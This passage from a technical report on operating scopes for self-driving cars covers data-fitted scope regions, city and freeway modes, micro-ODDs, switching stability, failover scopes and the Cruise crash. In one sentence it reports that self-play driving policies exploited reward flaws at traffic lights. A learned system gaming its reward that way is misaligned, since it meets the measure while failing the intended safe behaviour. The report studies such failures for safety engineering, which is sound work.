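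The solver can also check the rules alone by searching for a situation that satisfies them. If none exists, the rules contradict one another and the scope is empty. Rafie and colleagues timed the tool on up to 5,000 situations, with scopes of 6 and 1,000 variables, and found that running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

This check catches contradictions, but a dangerous rule can still be consistent. A scope that allowed 100 km/h in the wet with 30 metres of visibility would pass unless the engineers also gave the solver the stopping-distance formula and had it search for violations.

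### Fitting a region to data

The remaining option is to define the region from records of past operation. Christensen and colleagues propose this for systems whose dependencies are too complex to write down beforehand, for example because they involve the weather, and for older systems that never had a complete description.

The simplest fitted region is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the records. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. Because it is convex, it also includes any gaps between the records. Christensen and colleagues replace the hull with a region built from kernels, which are functions that peak at a recorded point and decrease with distance.

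The developers sort their records into those that belong in the scope and those known to fall outside it. They randomly set aside some of the in-scope records for later calibration. Among the rest, they merge records that the sensors could not have distinguished, since a car waiting at a red light for a minute would otherwise produce hundreds of copies of one situation. Each remaining record is an anchor point.

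**Scoring closeness to one anchor.** For an anchor xᵢ, the affinity of a new point x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

where k runs over the parameters and wᵢₖ is the width of the kernel in parameter k. The affinity is 1 at the anchor and approaches 0 far away. The widths come from the data. The method takes the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour and multiplies it by √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors, the largest width is thus about 2.6 typical gaps, enough to bridge the space between neighbours. Isolated anchors get much narrower kernels, so that one stray record doesn't open up a large area.

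**Combining the scores.** The total affinity is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors each give a point an affinity of 0.5, the total is 0.75. Several nearby anchors therefore reinforce one another, but the total never exceeds 1.

To apply known exclusions, the developers choose a small ceiling, such as 0.01, for the affinity at every record known to be out of scope. The algorithm finds the record that exceeds the ceiling by the most, picks the anchor that contributes most to that record's affinity, shrinks that anchor's kernel, and repeats. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends with every such record under the ceiling, but the guarantee doesn't cover the space between those records.

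A point counts as inside the region when its total affinity reaches a threshold, which comes from calibration records that the developers set aside. Suppose there are 999 of these records and the developers accept a 10% risk of wrongly excluding an in-scope point, which Christensen and colleagues call the false-exclusion budget. The algorithm sets the threshold at the 100th lowest of the 999 affinities. A future in-scope record then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it, provided that it comes from the same mix of conditions as the calibration records. The budget does not limit how often the region wrongly includes an out-of-scope point.

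Suppose the running example had only two anchors, one at 35 km/h with 60 metres of visibility and one at 90 km/h with 300 metres, and both kernels were 10 km/h and 50 metres wide. A car at 40 km/h with 70 metres of visibility would have an affinity of about 0.87, nearly all of it from the slow anchor. A car at 90 km/h with 60 metres would have an affinity of about 0.00001. A box drawn around the two anchors would include this second car, since both of its values appear in the records. The kernels put it far outside, because no record combines the two values.

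The region excludes fast driving in fog here only because the recorded drivers slowed down. If they had often driven at 90 km/h in fog and happened not to crash, those records would also be anchors, and the region would include that behaviour.

### How well the fitted region performs

Christensen and colleagues first tried the method on invented shapes whose true boundaries they knew. The table compares the kernel region with the convex hull, using 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5. Overlap is the area that the fitted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

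| True shape | Overlap, kernel region | Overlap, convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |

The hull does slightly better on the ring, even though it fills in the hole. The hole takes up only a sixteenth of the disc, so filling it reduces the overlap only a little, and the kernel region loses about as much through small errors along its edges. If the hole represented a dangerous combination of parameters, the hull would be a much worse choice. The points it wrongly accepts lie 0.358 units from the true boundary on average, compared with 0.144 for the kernel region, whose errors are mostly close to the boundary.

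Established statistical methods distinguished inside from outside at least as well as the kernel method. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of a few bell-shaped clouds, ranked points slightly better on all five test shapes. Christensen and colleagues want a region that respects known exclusions and comes out the same regardless of the order of the records, since both properties help someone who has to defend it before a regulator. They don't claim to have a better density estimator.

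The fifth shape had five dimensions, like the running example. With the fixed threshold of 0.5, the region wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the true shape, because so many kernels overlapped that affinities were close to 1 almost everywhere. The calibrated threshold largely fixed this. In a separate experiment on three shapes, including the five-dimensional one, it excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points and kept false exclusions close to the chosen budget.

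### The collision-avoidance tests

The larger tests used data for two learned systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The vertical system had 622,110 anchors and the horizontal one 385,925.

In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues cut a hole in the vertical data. They declared out of scope every state in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They then built regions from other records and counted how many points from the hole each region wrongly accepted:

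- The convex hull accepted 54.7%.
- The kernel region accepted 4.2%, without any information about the hole.
- The kernel region with known exclusions accepted 0.55%.

The 4.2% is the most impressive of these figures because the method could use only the absence of data. The 0.55% needs more caution because it required 62,192 records labelled as out of scope, and anyone able to label them already knew the rule. A conditional rule (exclude if within 300 feet and 8 seconds) would have made the same exclusion with no wrong acceptances. Fitted exclusions make more sense when developers have examples of trouble but can't write a rule that describes it.

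Keeping out-of-scope points out of the region also excluded many in-scope points. At a false-exclusion budget of 10%, recall, the share of sampled in-scope points that the region contained, was only 59.2% for the vertical system and 46.1% for the horizontal one. Precision, the share of accepted points that were in scope, stayed above 99%. The low recall is compatible with the 10% budget because the budget applies to future records that resemble past ones, while the recall test also sampled parts of the scope that the recorded flights had never visited.

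The recall test shows little about dependence between parameters, though, because the official scopes used as the right answer are boxes, with an independent range for each parameter. An engineer with the specification could have written them down exactly in a few lines. The test does show that the fitted region stays inside a known box and leaves much of it out.

The method is weaker when parameters are strongly linked. Its kernels can stretch along the axes of the graph but cannot tilt, so it needs many of them to cover a slanted band. In a test on narrow bands with 1,000 anchors, the overlap was 0.916 for a level band, 0.808 for a band at 45 degrees and 0.744 for a steeper one. More data improved the results in every case.

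The kernels treat numerical differences as distances, which also causes problems for categories and angles. If a developer coded dry, damp, wet and standing water as 0 to 3, dry would be three times as far from standing water as from damp. Bearings of 179° and −179° count as far apart, although the angle between them is only 2°.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limitation, which is that the region reflects where operational data are dense, "not which operating conditions are safe". It therefore includes unsafe conditions that the fleet recorded and excludes safe ones that it didn't. They have not tested what happens when conditions change between development and service, or when some records are mislabelled. They describe the region as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case, and as a support for expert-written scopes.

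### Using rules and data together

For the car, it makes sense to write the dependencies that engineers understand, such as stopping distance, as rules or linear constraints. Readers can see from these why a combination of parameter values is excluded, and they also hold in places where nobody has driven. If the rules for one type of road have little in common with those for another, it may be better to split the scope into separate modes.

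Fitting a region to the records and comparing it with the rules can then reveal disagreements. If the rules allow a point that is far from every record, the safety claim there rests on reasoning alone, so the point needs data or a test. If the rules exclude a point with many records, the rule may be too strict, or cars may be regularly driving outside their scope. The records look the same in both cases, so an expert has to work out which it is.

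## Dividing the scope into modes such as city and highway

A mode is a part of an operating scope with its own limits, requirements and evidence. The car in the running example has one scope for freeways and city streets, with a single set of limits and promised failure rate. Its developers could instead define a freeway mode and a city mode. They would then have to test both modes and the transitions between them, so they need a good reason to split the scope.

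### When to split a scope

Splitting the scope into modes makes sense when a single set of limits and a single body of evidence would mislead the people who rely on them. Two parts of the scope may differ in their hazards, the behaviour the controller needs, or the safe way to stop. Developers may also have far more data for one part than for the other. If a car has driven ten thousand hours without a failure but spent only 200 of them on freeways, the total is weak evidence about how it performs on freeways.

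A figure for all roads can hide worse performance in one mode. Fortune (2025) reported tracking-website data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. In city driving, FSD went only 40 miles between critical interventions, well below the same website's figure for all roads.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, propose dividing a scope into many small pieces. Their criteria for where to divide it also suit large modes:

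- *Permissiveness* is how freely a system can operate without breaking its safety limits. A split is useful only if it allows noticeably looser limits in a common situation.
- *Temporal stability* means that conditions last. A flat, dry road with no rain forecast can have its own mode, but a road near freezing needs one that allows for patches of ice.
- *Observability* means that the car can tell which mode applies. It may have to try its brakes occasionally to check how well they work.
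- *External information*, such as messages from other vehicles, can help the car choose a mode, although the messages may be wrong.

A split between city and freeway meets these criteria well. The map shows the type of road, a freeway trip usually lasts for minutes, and the two modes need very different limits. A split between icy and ice-free roads would fail the observability criterion because ice is hard to detect reliably. One cautious mode for any road that might be icy is safer.

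### City and freeway compared

The figures in this table are illustrative and assume the same dry-road braking as the earlier stopping-distance calculation. The time to react is how long the car can wait before braking for a stationary obstacle that has just come into view.

| | City street | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Other road users | pedestrians, cyclists, crossing and oncoming traffic | mostly vehicles going the same way |
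| Sight distance | 40 m, because of corners and parked cars | 200 m |
| Stopping distance | 23 m | 78 m |
| Time to react | 1.7 s | 4.9 s |
| Where to pull over | usually the kerb | the shoulder or the next exit |

On a clear day, freeways are easier to drive on than city streets. Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, notes that a car on a freeway mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance, which is why many self-driving projects started there. Google's project, which later became Waymo, could drive on freeways under human supervision by 2013, but Waymo didn't offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup (quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*).

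The table suggests why. If visibility falls to 100 metres, the minimum in the example, the time to react on the freeway drops from 4.9 to 1.3 seconds, less than in the city. Late detection also does more harm at freeway speed. Freeway driving is mostly easy, with a few dangerous moments, so a model that copies ordinary driving has few examples of them to learn from.

One pair of limits on speed and visibility is a poor compromise here too. With two modes, the developers could limit speed to 50 km/h in the city and allow driving there in much lower visibility.

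Developers can divide a scope into modes that share the same software. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo uses the same software and sensors on freeways as on city streets. Waymo added closed-course and simulation tests for freeways, and it aims to have a car that needs to pull over leave the freeway first. It also opened freeway trips to its employees (Waymo, 2024) before offering them to the public. In this report's terms, freeway driving is a separate mode with a shared controller.

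### One model for every road

A single model learns from all the data. People occasionally walk on freeways, for instance after a breakdown. A model trained only on freeway recordings would have few examples of pedestrians, but city recordings contain thousands.

Varied data can also help more than a larger amount from one source. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained models that give each driving scene a "surprise" score, and tested them on scenes from Miami and Austin. A model trained on 63,000 scenes from two data sets combined had an average score of 0.228, compared with 0.273 for the same number of scenes from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, and 0.264 for 200,000 scenes from the data set that supplied the tests. The scores measure how unusual a scene looks to the model, so a model with lower scores doesn't necessarily drive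 better.

The drawback of a single model is interference between tasks. During training, each batch of examples yields a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to do better on that batch. If the freeway gradient would raise a weight and the city gradient would lower it, progress on one kind of driving can undo progress on the other. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) measured this in robots of different builds that shared one policy (a model that chooses actions). Robots whose gradients agreed with the others' gained from joint training, and those whose gradients conflicted tended to lose. The correlation between gradient agreement and gain was 0.815 on a data set dominated by poor examples. City and freeway driving involve the same vehicle and mostly the same physics, so they may well interfere less.

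A model can also average behaviours that should stay separate. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that minimises its squared error will steer between the two paths, into the obstacle. *GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of averaging as its main reason for using several models.

### How Tesla merged its city and highway software

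Tesla has merged its city and highway software twice. Its notes for FSD Beta version 11, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes*, announced a single system for vision and planning on and off the highway. The new system replaced highway software that was more than four years old. Tesla had designed the old software for simple manoeuvres within lanes, and some of its networks used only one frame from one camera at a time.

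Version 12 separated city and highway software again. According to Tesla's release notes, as reported by Tesla Oracle (2024), a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Highway driving stayed on the older kind of software. In July 2024, Teslarati reported, Musk posted that version 12.5 "will finally combine the city and highway software stacks".

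The wide release came in November 2024 with version 12.5.6.3, for cars with Tesla's newer computer. In a post quoted in full in Electrek's *Tesla pushes end-to-end neural networks for highway driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of self-driving, wrote that FSD now used end-to-end networks on highways, city streets and parking lots. He expected highway driving to be "smoother, more natural and even safer", but gave no figures.

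It isn't clear that this produced a single network. Elluswamy used the plural, and Tesla Oracle suspected that Tesla still developed two systems separately and shipped them under one version number. Some behaviour still depended on the road. In version 12.6, drivers could choose a speed profile only on roads with speed limits of at least 50 mph, according to the notes in Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.25.10 (FSD 12.6)*.

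Tesla also continues to divide its safety evidence by road type. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting a request for European approval, compares supervised FSD with manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It reports that major collisions were 69% lower with FSD on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local roads. The comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic or time of day, and drivers may choose to use FSD when conditions are easier.

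### One model that receives its mode as an input

Developers can also give a single model the mode as an extra input. The modes then share most of the model's weights, and the input changes the model's behaviour where the modes differ.

The best evidence for this design comes from Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained one policy to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. Extra inputs specified which kind of road user the policy was controlling and how much weight to put on progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simulator randomized these weights, so the traffic included cautious drivers and others who ran red lights.

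After 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, this one policy beat the best specialist on each of three driving benchmarks without training on their data. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from real recordings, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute all 15 to other road users or to faults in the test. On Waymax, another benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged 5 of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

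These results show that a generalist can beat specialists, but the same may not hold for city and freeway modes in a real car. The extra inputs described the road user and driving style, not the type of road. The policy also received positions and speeds directly, whereas a real car has to estimate them from sensor data.

Later work suggests that the variety of training matters as much as the amount. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies against copies of themselves for 100 billion steps without varying the reward weights. A policy with a simple reward hardly ever collided with traffic like itself, but did much worse against traffic that followed a standard hand-written model. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used Gigaflow's ideas to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, but did not match Gigaflow's results. Its policies ignored stop signs, exploited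 flaws in the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

A mode input also has to distinguish the situations that call for different driving. Some earlier driving models received a navigation command such as "turn left" or "go straight". Wan and colleagues point out that overtaking one vehicle can involve three of these commands, so the command doesn't identify the maneuver as overtaking. The input can also be wrong. If the map places the car on a freeway when it is on the street below, the model receives a freeway label with an image of a street, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

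### Separate models with a selector

Separate models let developers train, test and replace the freeway controller without changing the city one. However, each model learns from less data, and the system needs a selector to choose between them.

Wan and colleagues compared several versions of this design in simulation. Their models drove 220 short routes using one front camera, and the selector chose among five experts for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. The driving score is a benchmark measure, and higher is better.

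| Design | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 60.73 | 68 (30.91%) |
| Five experts without assigned types of scene | 59.23 | 64 (29.09%) |
| Five experts, each trained on one type of scene | 62.38 | 71 (32.27%) |
| The same five, with a generalist for uncertain cases | 65.39 | 83 (37.73%) |

Specialising on its own gained only three routes, which could easily be luck. Adding the generalist gained another twelve. The selector gives each expert a probability, and the generalist takes over when the probabilities are spread widely enough. In a separate check on recorded scenes, the generalist took over only 6.29% of the time. Some of the gain may therefore have come from training, since the generalist learned from all the data and helped shape the image features that every expert used.

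The selector identified the type of scene correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 2.87% of the time when the car had to give way. Those scenes made up 3.2% of the data, and a front camera can't show a vehicle approaching from behind. The selector sent 62% of the give-way scenes to the overtaking expert and 7% to the generalist. Because it was seldom uncertain in these scenes, even though it was usually wrong, a fallback that depended on its uncertainty rarely helped.

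A wrong choice can be worse than having no learned policy. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) combined a conventional planner with a policy trained only at intersections, then tested the combination on merging onto a highway. In the hardest traffic, the combination succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and the planner alone in 87.8%. The policy had learned to adjust its speed for traffic from several directions, which didn't suit merging.

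New places also pose a problem, because the right expert may not exist. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) used a planner with four experts, one for each training area. They tried eight ways of choosing an expert on three unfamiliar maps, and none beat always using the Nagoya expert. One selector separated the training areas perfectly but sent most of the new scenes to an expert that did badly on them.

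Li and colleagues measured how far each planned path strayed sideways from the direction of the starting lane. The Nagoya expert's paths strayed 13.7 metres on average, and a perfect selector would have reduced this by only 0.9 metres. Retraining on 20 scenes from one of the new areas worked much better, reducing the average from 12.4 to 6.9 metres in a separate set of tests. However, retraining on the new scenes alone increased the total error in the old areas by 17 to 38 metres. Mixing in 200 old scenes kept this increase to 0.9 metres.

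These were open-loop tests, in which the planner proposes a path but the car doesn't follow it. When Li and colleagues let the planner drive in a simulator after a related kind of retraining, it drove worse even though its paths had looked better. In Singapore, the sideways error fell by 35%, but the driving score also fell, from 0.858 to 0.598. Their tests didn't include a model trained on all areas together, so the results are stronger evidence against selectors than for any particular alternative.

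This evidence supports splitting the scope into modes more readily than splitting the controller into separate models. Giving each mode its own limits, tests and fallbacks directly addresses the differences between city and freeway driving. Separate models make sense when tests show interference between modes, or when developers need to change one mode without retesting the others.

### Micro-ODDs

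Koopman and colleagues divide the scope much further, into what they call micro-ODDs. One might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a dry, fairly flat divided highway. Others can be large and require cautious driving, such as one for any icy hill.

They apply the idea to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the company Mobileye for checking whether a car's behaviour is safe. For a car following another, the rules require a gap of at least

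d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

where v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed, ρ the follower's delay before braking and a its greatest acceleration during that delay. The follower can brake at b or better, and the leader at c or worse. The first three terms are the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the distance the leader covers while stopping.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two vehicles at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds. They expressed braking in g, the acceleration due to gravity. Some of their results, rounded to the nearest metre, are:

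| Follower's braking | Leader brakes at 0.7 to 1.0 g | Leader brakes at more than 1 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g (ice) | 695 m | 727 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g (good road) | 41 m | 72 m |

A single rule for all of these conditions would require a following distance of 727 metres, even on a dry summer day. With micro-ODDs, the car can follow at 41 metres on a good road and leave long gaps only on ice. Each micro-ODD also gives engineers a definite worst case to reproduce in a physical test.

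In this design, the safety check is divided into modes, but the learned controller doesn't have to be. The check restricts what the controller may do, and it is a formula, so engineers can prove properties of it that they can't prove of a neural network. The proof still depends on the formula being correct. Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula compared only the two vehicles' stopping positions, so it missed collisions during braking, and they added a correction.

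The proof also holds only if the car has chosen the right micro-ODD. A car that assumes a good road and follows at 41 metres could hit the car ahead if it can brake at only 0.3 g. Koopman and colleagues accept this and put all the uncertainty into the choice of micro-ODD, where the car can use information about the situation. A child is unlikely to run into the road at midnight but quite likely to follow a ball, so the car should switch to a micro-ODD with a very low speed when it detects a rolling ball. They leave the mathematics of these switches to future work.

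Dividing the scope more finely creates more boundaries and more chances to choose the wrong micro-ODD. It can also leave gaps where no micro-ODD applies. Koopman and colleagues suggest covering the area outside the scope with defensive regions, in which the car usually tries to stop safely. Inside the scope, developers could start with one cautious micro-ODD, such as driving below 20 km/h, and add more permissive ones as they finish testing them.

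### Handing over between modes

When the controller switches from one mode to another, the car's state must be within the scope of both. If the city mode covers speeds up to 50 km/h and the freeway mode starts at 70, neither applies to a car accelerating through 60 km/h on a ramp. The developers could extend the city mode to 70 km/h on ramps and start the freeway mode at 50, so that the controller can switch anywhere between those speeds.

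A handover between modes can be unsafe even when their speed ranges overlap. For example, a car leaving the freeway at 70 km/h might switch to the city mode 30 metres before a red light. Both modes cover that speed, but the car needs about 41 metres to stop. The developers should require that the new mode can handle the road ahead as well as the current speed, and move the handover earlier if it can't. Separate controllers may also keep information from one moment to the next, such as the tracks of nearby vehicles, and the new controller needs this information before it takes over.

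The thresholds for entering and leaving a mode should differ (hysteresis). If the car changed modes at 60 km/h, it would switch repeatedly in traffic that varied between 58 and 62. If it entered the freeway mode at 65 and left at 55, that traffic would cause no switches. The map's road type changes less often than the car's speed, but an error of a few metres can still move the car's estimated position between a freeway and the street beside it.

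The same principle works when a selector compares controllers by a score. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999), a supervisor keeps an error score for each candidate controller and switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest. With h = 0.5, the current score must be at least 1.5 times the lowest. A larger h makes switches rarer but keeps a poor controller running for longer.

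### Why two stable controllers can fail together

A stable controller brings a system back to its desired state after a disturbance. Alternating between two stable controllers can nevertheless drive the system further and further away. In a simple invented example, x is a car's distance from the lane centre and y is its heading error, both in arbitrary units. At each step, the two controllers change these errors as follows:

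- Controller A: new x = 0.5x + 2y, new y = 0.5y
- Controller B: new x = 0.5x, new y = 2x + 0.5y

Either controller alone eventually reduces both errors to zero. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, controller B produces (0.5, 2), (0.25, 2), (0.125, 1.5) and then (0.06, 1). The heading error rises to 2 before it shrinks.

Alternating B and A from the same start gives (0.5, 2), (4.25, 1), (2.13, 9) and (19.06, 4.5). Each controller temporarily increases one error while correcting the other, and each switch comes before the increase has died away. The car leaves the road, even though each controller would pass a stability test on its own.

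*Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains the usual remedy in terms of energy. Each switch can add energy, but the stable controllers have time to remove it if switches are far enough apart.

### How long to wait between switches

Hespanha and Morse prove that switching among stable linear systems is safe if it is slow enough on average. They extend the result to nonlinear systems that meet certain conditions. The proof gives each controller p a Lyapunov function Vₚ, which measures how far the system is from its desired state. It is zero at that state and positive everywhere else. Two numbers describe these functions:

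- 2λ is a guaranteed rate of recovery. While a controller is active, its own V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), where t is the time in seconds.
- μ is the largest factor by which one controller's V can exceed another's in the same state. A switch can therefore multiply the measured error by at most μ.

After k switches in T seconds, the measured error is at most

μᵏ × e^(−2λT)

times its initial value. The growth from switching is k ln μ and the guaranteed shrinkage is 2λT, both on a logarithmic scale. Shrinkage wins if the average time between switches, τ = T/k, satisfies

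τ > ln(μ) / (2λ)

Hespanha and Morse state only that a sufficiently long average exists, but this formula follows from their conditions. With μ = 4 and 2λ = 0.5 per second, ln 4 is about 1.386, so the average time between switches must exceed about 2.8 seconds. The limit on the error falls by 46% per switch with a switch every 4 seconds, but grows by 47% with a switch every 2 seconds. The car might still be stable at 2 seconds, since the formula assumes the worst case at every switch, but stability is no longer guaranteed.

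Because the condition concerns an average, it allows occasional quick switches. The number of switches in any period of length T must be at most N₀ + T/τ, where N₀ is a fixed allowance for bursts. Quick switches are useful in an emergency. If the car had to stay in each mode for at least 2.8 seconds, it would travel 78 metres at 100 km/h before it could drop an unsuitable controller. Hespanha and Morse warn that a forced wait can let the state of a nonlinear system grow without limit in a finite time.

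The car may also detect a change of mode late. *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* (Vu and Morgansen) shows that guaranteeing stability for linear systems with such delays requires an upper limit on the delay and a long enough average time between switches.

### Applying the condition to a learned controller

To use the formula, developers need a V for each controller and values of μ and λ that hold in every state the car might reach. They can calculate these from the equations of a linear controller, but a neural network that steers from camera images has no such short equations. Its behaviour depends on the image, which depends on the weather, the road and other road users. A car in traffic also has no single state to return to, because the desired position and speed keep changing.

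The developers could estimate λ by disturbing the car in a simulator and timing its recovery. But even 10,000 tests could miss the slowest recovery, and the formula is valid only with a rate that always holds. Suppose the developers estimate from the tests that 2λ = 0.5 per second, but the true value in low sun on a wet road is 0.2. The required average waiting time then rises from 2.8 to 6.9 seconds. If the controller doesn't recover at all in some part of the scope, no waiting time is long enough.

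Changing the mode input of a single model can change its behaviour as abruptly as switching to another model. The risk is smaller when the modes share a controller and differ only in their limits, provided that the limits change gradually. For example, a car whose speed cap rises from 50 km/h to 100 km/h can accelerate over several seconds. Developers can also plan mode switches for straight stretches of road at a steady speed, where errors are already small, but they can seldom choose where a switch happens after a fault.

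## Scopes for degraded and failover operation

A fault can put a car outside its scope just as fog can. In the running example, visibility of 60 metres breaks one limit and a cracked lens breaks another. The car can often avoid fog or wait for it to lift, but it cannot get away from a fault, which may occur without warning. If the scope covers only a car without faults, the developers' promise no longer applies once a camera fails, which might happen at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a freeway. The developers need further scopes for a car with a failed camera, and this need is one reason aviation engineers treat system health as a parameter.

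### From normal driving to a stop

Suppose the car has a long-range camera, a wide-angle camera and a radar. Its pedestrian detector needs a person to be at least 34 pixels high in the image. A person appears that tall to the long-range camera at up to 100 metres. The wide-angle camera has a focal length of 800 pixels instead of 2,000, so a person appears that tall only up to 40 metres. If a stone breaks the long-range camera, the car has to be able to stop within 40 metres. On a very wet road, where it brakes at 3 m/s², it can do that from about 50 km/h.

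These limits define a degraded mode, in which the car keeps driving within a narrower scope after a partial fault. If the second camera fails too, a backup controller takes over in failover mode and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The limits below are also invented.

| | Normal | Degraded | Failover | Minimal risk condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts when | all parts work | the long-range camera fails | both cameras fail, or the learned controller is no longer trustworthy | the car has stopped |
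| Controller | learned | learned | hand-written, using radar, map and motion sensors | brakes and hazard lights on |
| Road type | freeway or city street | city street, or freeway to the next exit | wherever the car is | shoulder, kerb or lane |
| Speed | at most 100 km/h | at most 50 km/h | at most 100 km/h, falling to 0 | 0 |
| Visibility | at least 100 m | at least 100 m | any | any |
| Road wetness | no standing water | no standing water | any | any |
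| Camera health | at least 0.9 in both | at least 0.9 in the wide-angle camera | any | any |
| Time allowed | no limit | 10 minutes | about 10 seconds | until help arrives |

The limits tighten from normal to degraded operation, but most of them disappear in failover. A car that can't meet the degraded limits can go straight to failover, but a car already in failover has no other controller to switch to. The backup controller therefore has to operate in fog, in standing water and with failed cameras. It has some chance of coping because it only has to keep the car in its lane and stop.

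### Where the car may stop

Stopping in lane can be more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 50 km/h on a dry city street, that driver stops in 37 metres, just under the 40-metre sight distance used in the earlier comparison of the two modes. At 100 km/h on a wet freeway, the driver needs 138 metres to stop. If visibility is 100 metres, the minimum in the example, the driver would hit the stopped car at about 63 km/h.

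The freeway mode should therefore stop the car on the shoulder or beyond an exit whenever the car can still steer and detect its surroundings. On a city street, stopping in lane is often safer than crossing a cycle lane with poor sensors, although a stopped car can block a tram or an ambulance.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In Smith's view, a car that waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably a Level 3 system, not Level 4. Smith also notes that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would be a weaker claim.

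### The state at takeover

A failover controller starts from whatever state the failed controller left, so its scope must contain every state in which it might have to take over. A car, for example, may be in a bend, halfway through a lane change or close behind a truck when the backup takes over.

If the developers copied the degraded limit of 50 km/h into the failover scope, the backup would be outside its scope in nearly every freeway failure. The degraded mode has a similar problem. A car that loses its long-range camera at 100 km/h needs about 7 seconds and 145 metres to slow to 50 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s². Until it slows to that speed, it can't stop within its 40-metre pedestrian detection range. Braking at 6 m/s² shortens the distance to 48 metres but makes a collision from behind more likely. The degraded mode needs separate limits for this transition and a written argument for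 why the risk is acceptable for a few seconds.

The failed controller may also have taken the car outside the normal scope before the fault was detected. At 100 km/h, a heading error of 2 degrees moves the car sideways by about a metre every second. If detection takes a second, the backup takes over a car that is about a metre off centre and still drifting.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet during a pull-over manoeuvre, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used that report and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the sequence:

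| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, eventually reaching 7.7 mph. |
| within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car gradually. |
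| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time. |

Pulling over is a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor side impact, because it gets the car out of traffic. But it was safe here only if nobody was under the car, and the car had no reliable way to check. A pedestrian was under it. The car's body hid much of her from its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

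The manoeuvre was unnecessary because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, which Exponent found it had failed to recognise, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman argues that the car had enough recent evidence of a struck pedestrian to require a decision from remote staff before it moved again. It waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. In its November 2023 recall, quoted by NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as software that might make the car pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

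Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a fallback plan that covered only such failures would not have applied to this crash. The degraded mode helped, because without it the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can try to ensure that the backup never receives a state it can't handle. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as describing an architecture that switches between a high-performance control subsystem and a high-assurance one. This is the Simplex architecture. For a learned controller, it has three parts:

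- The *learned controller* normally drives, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
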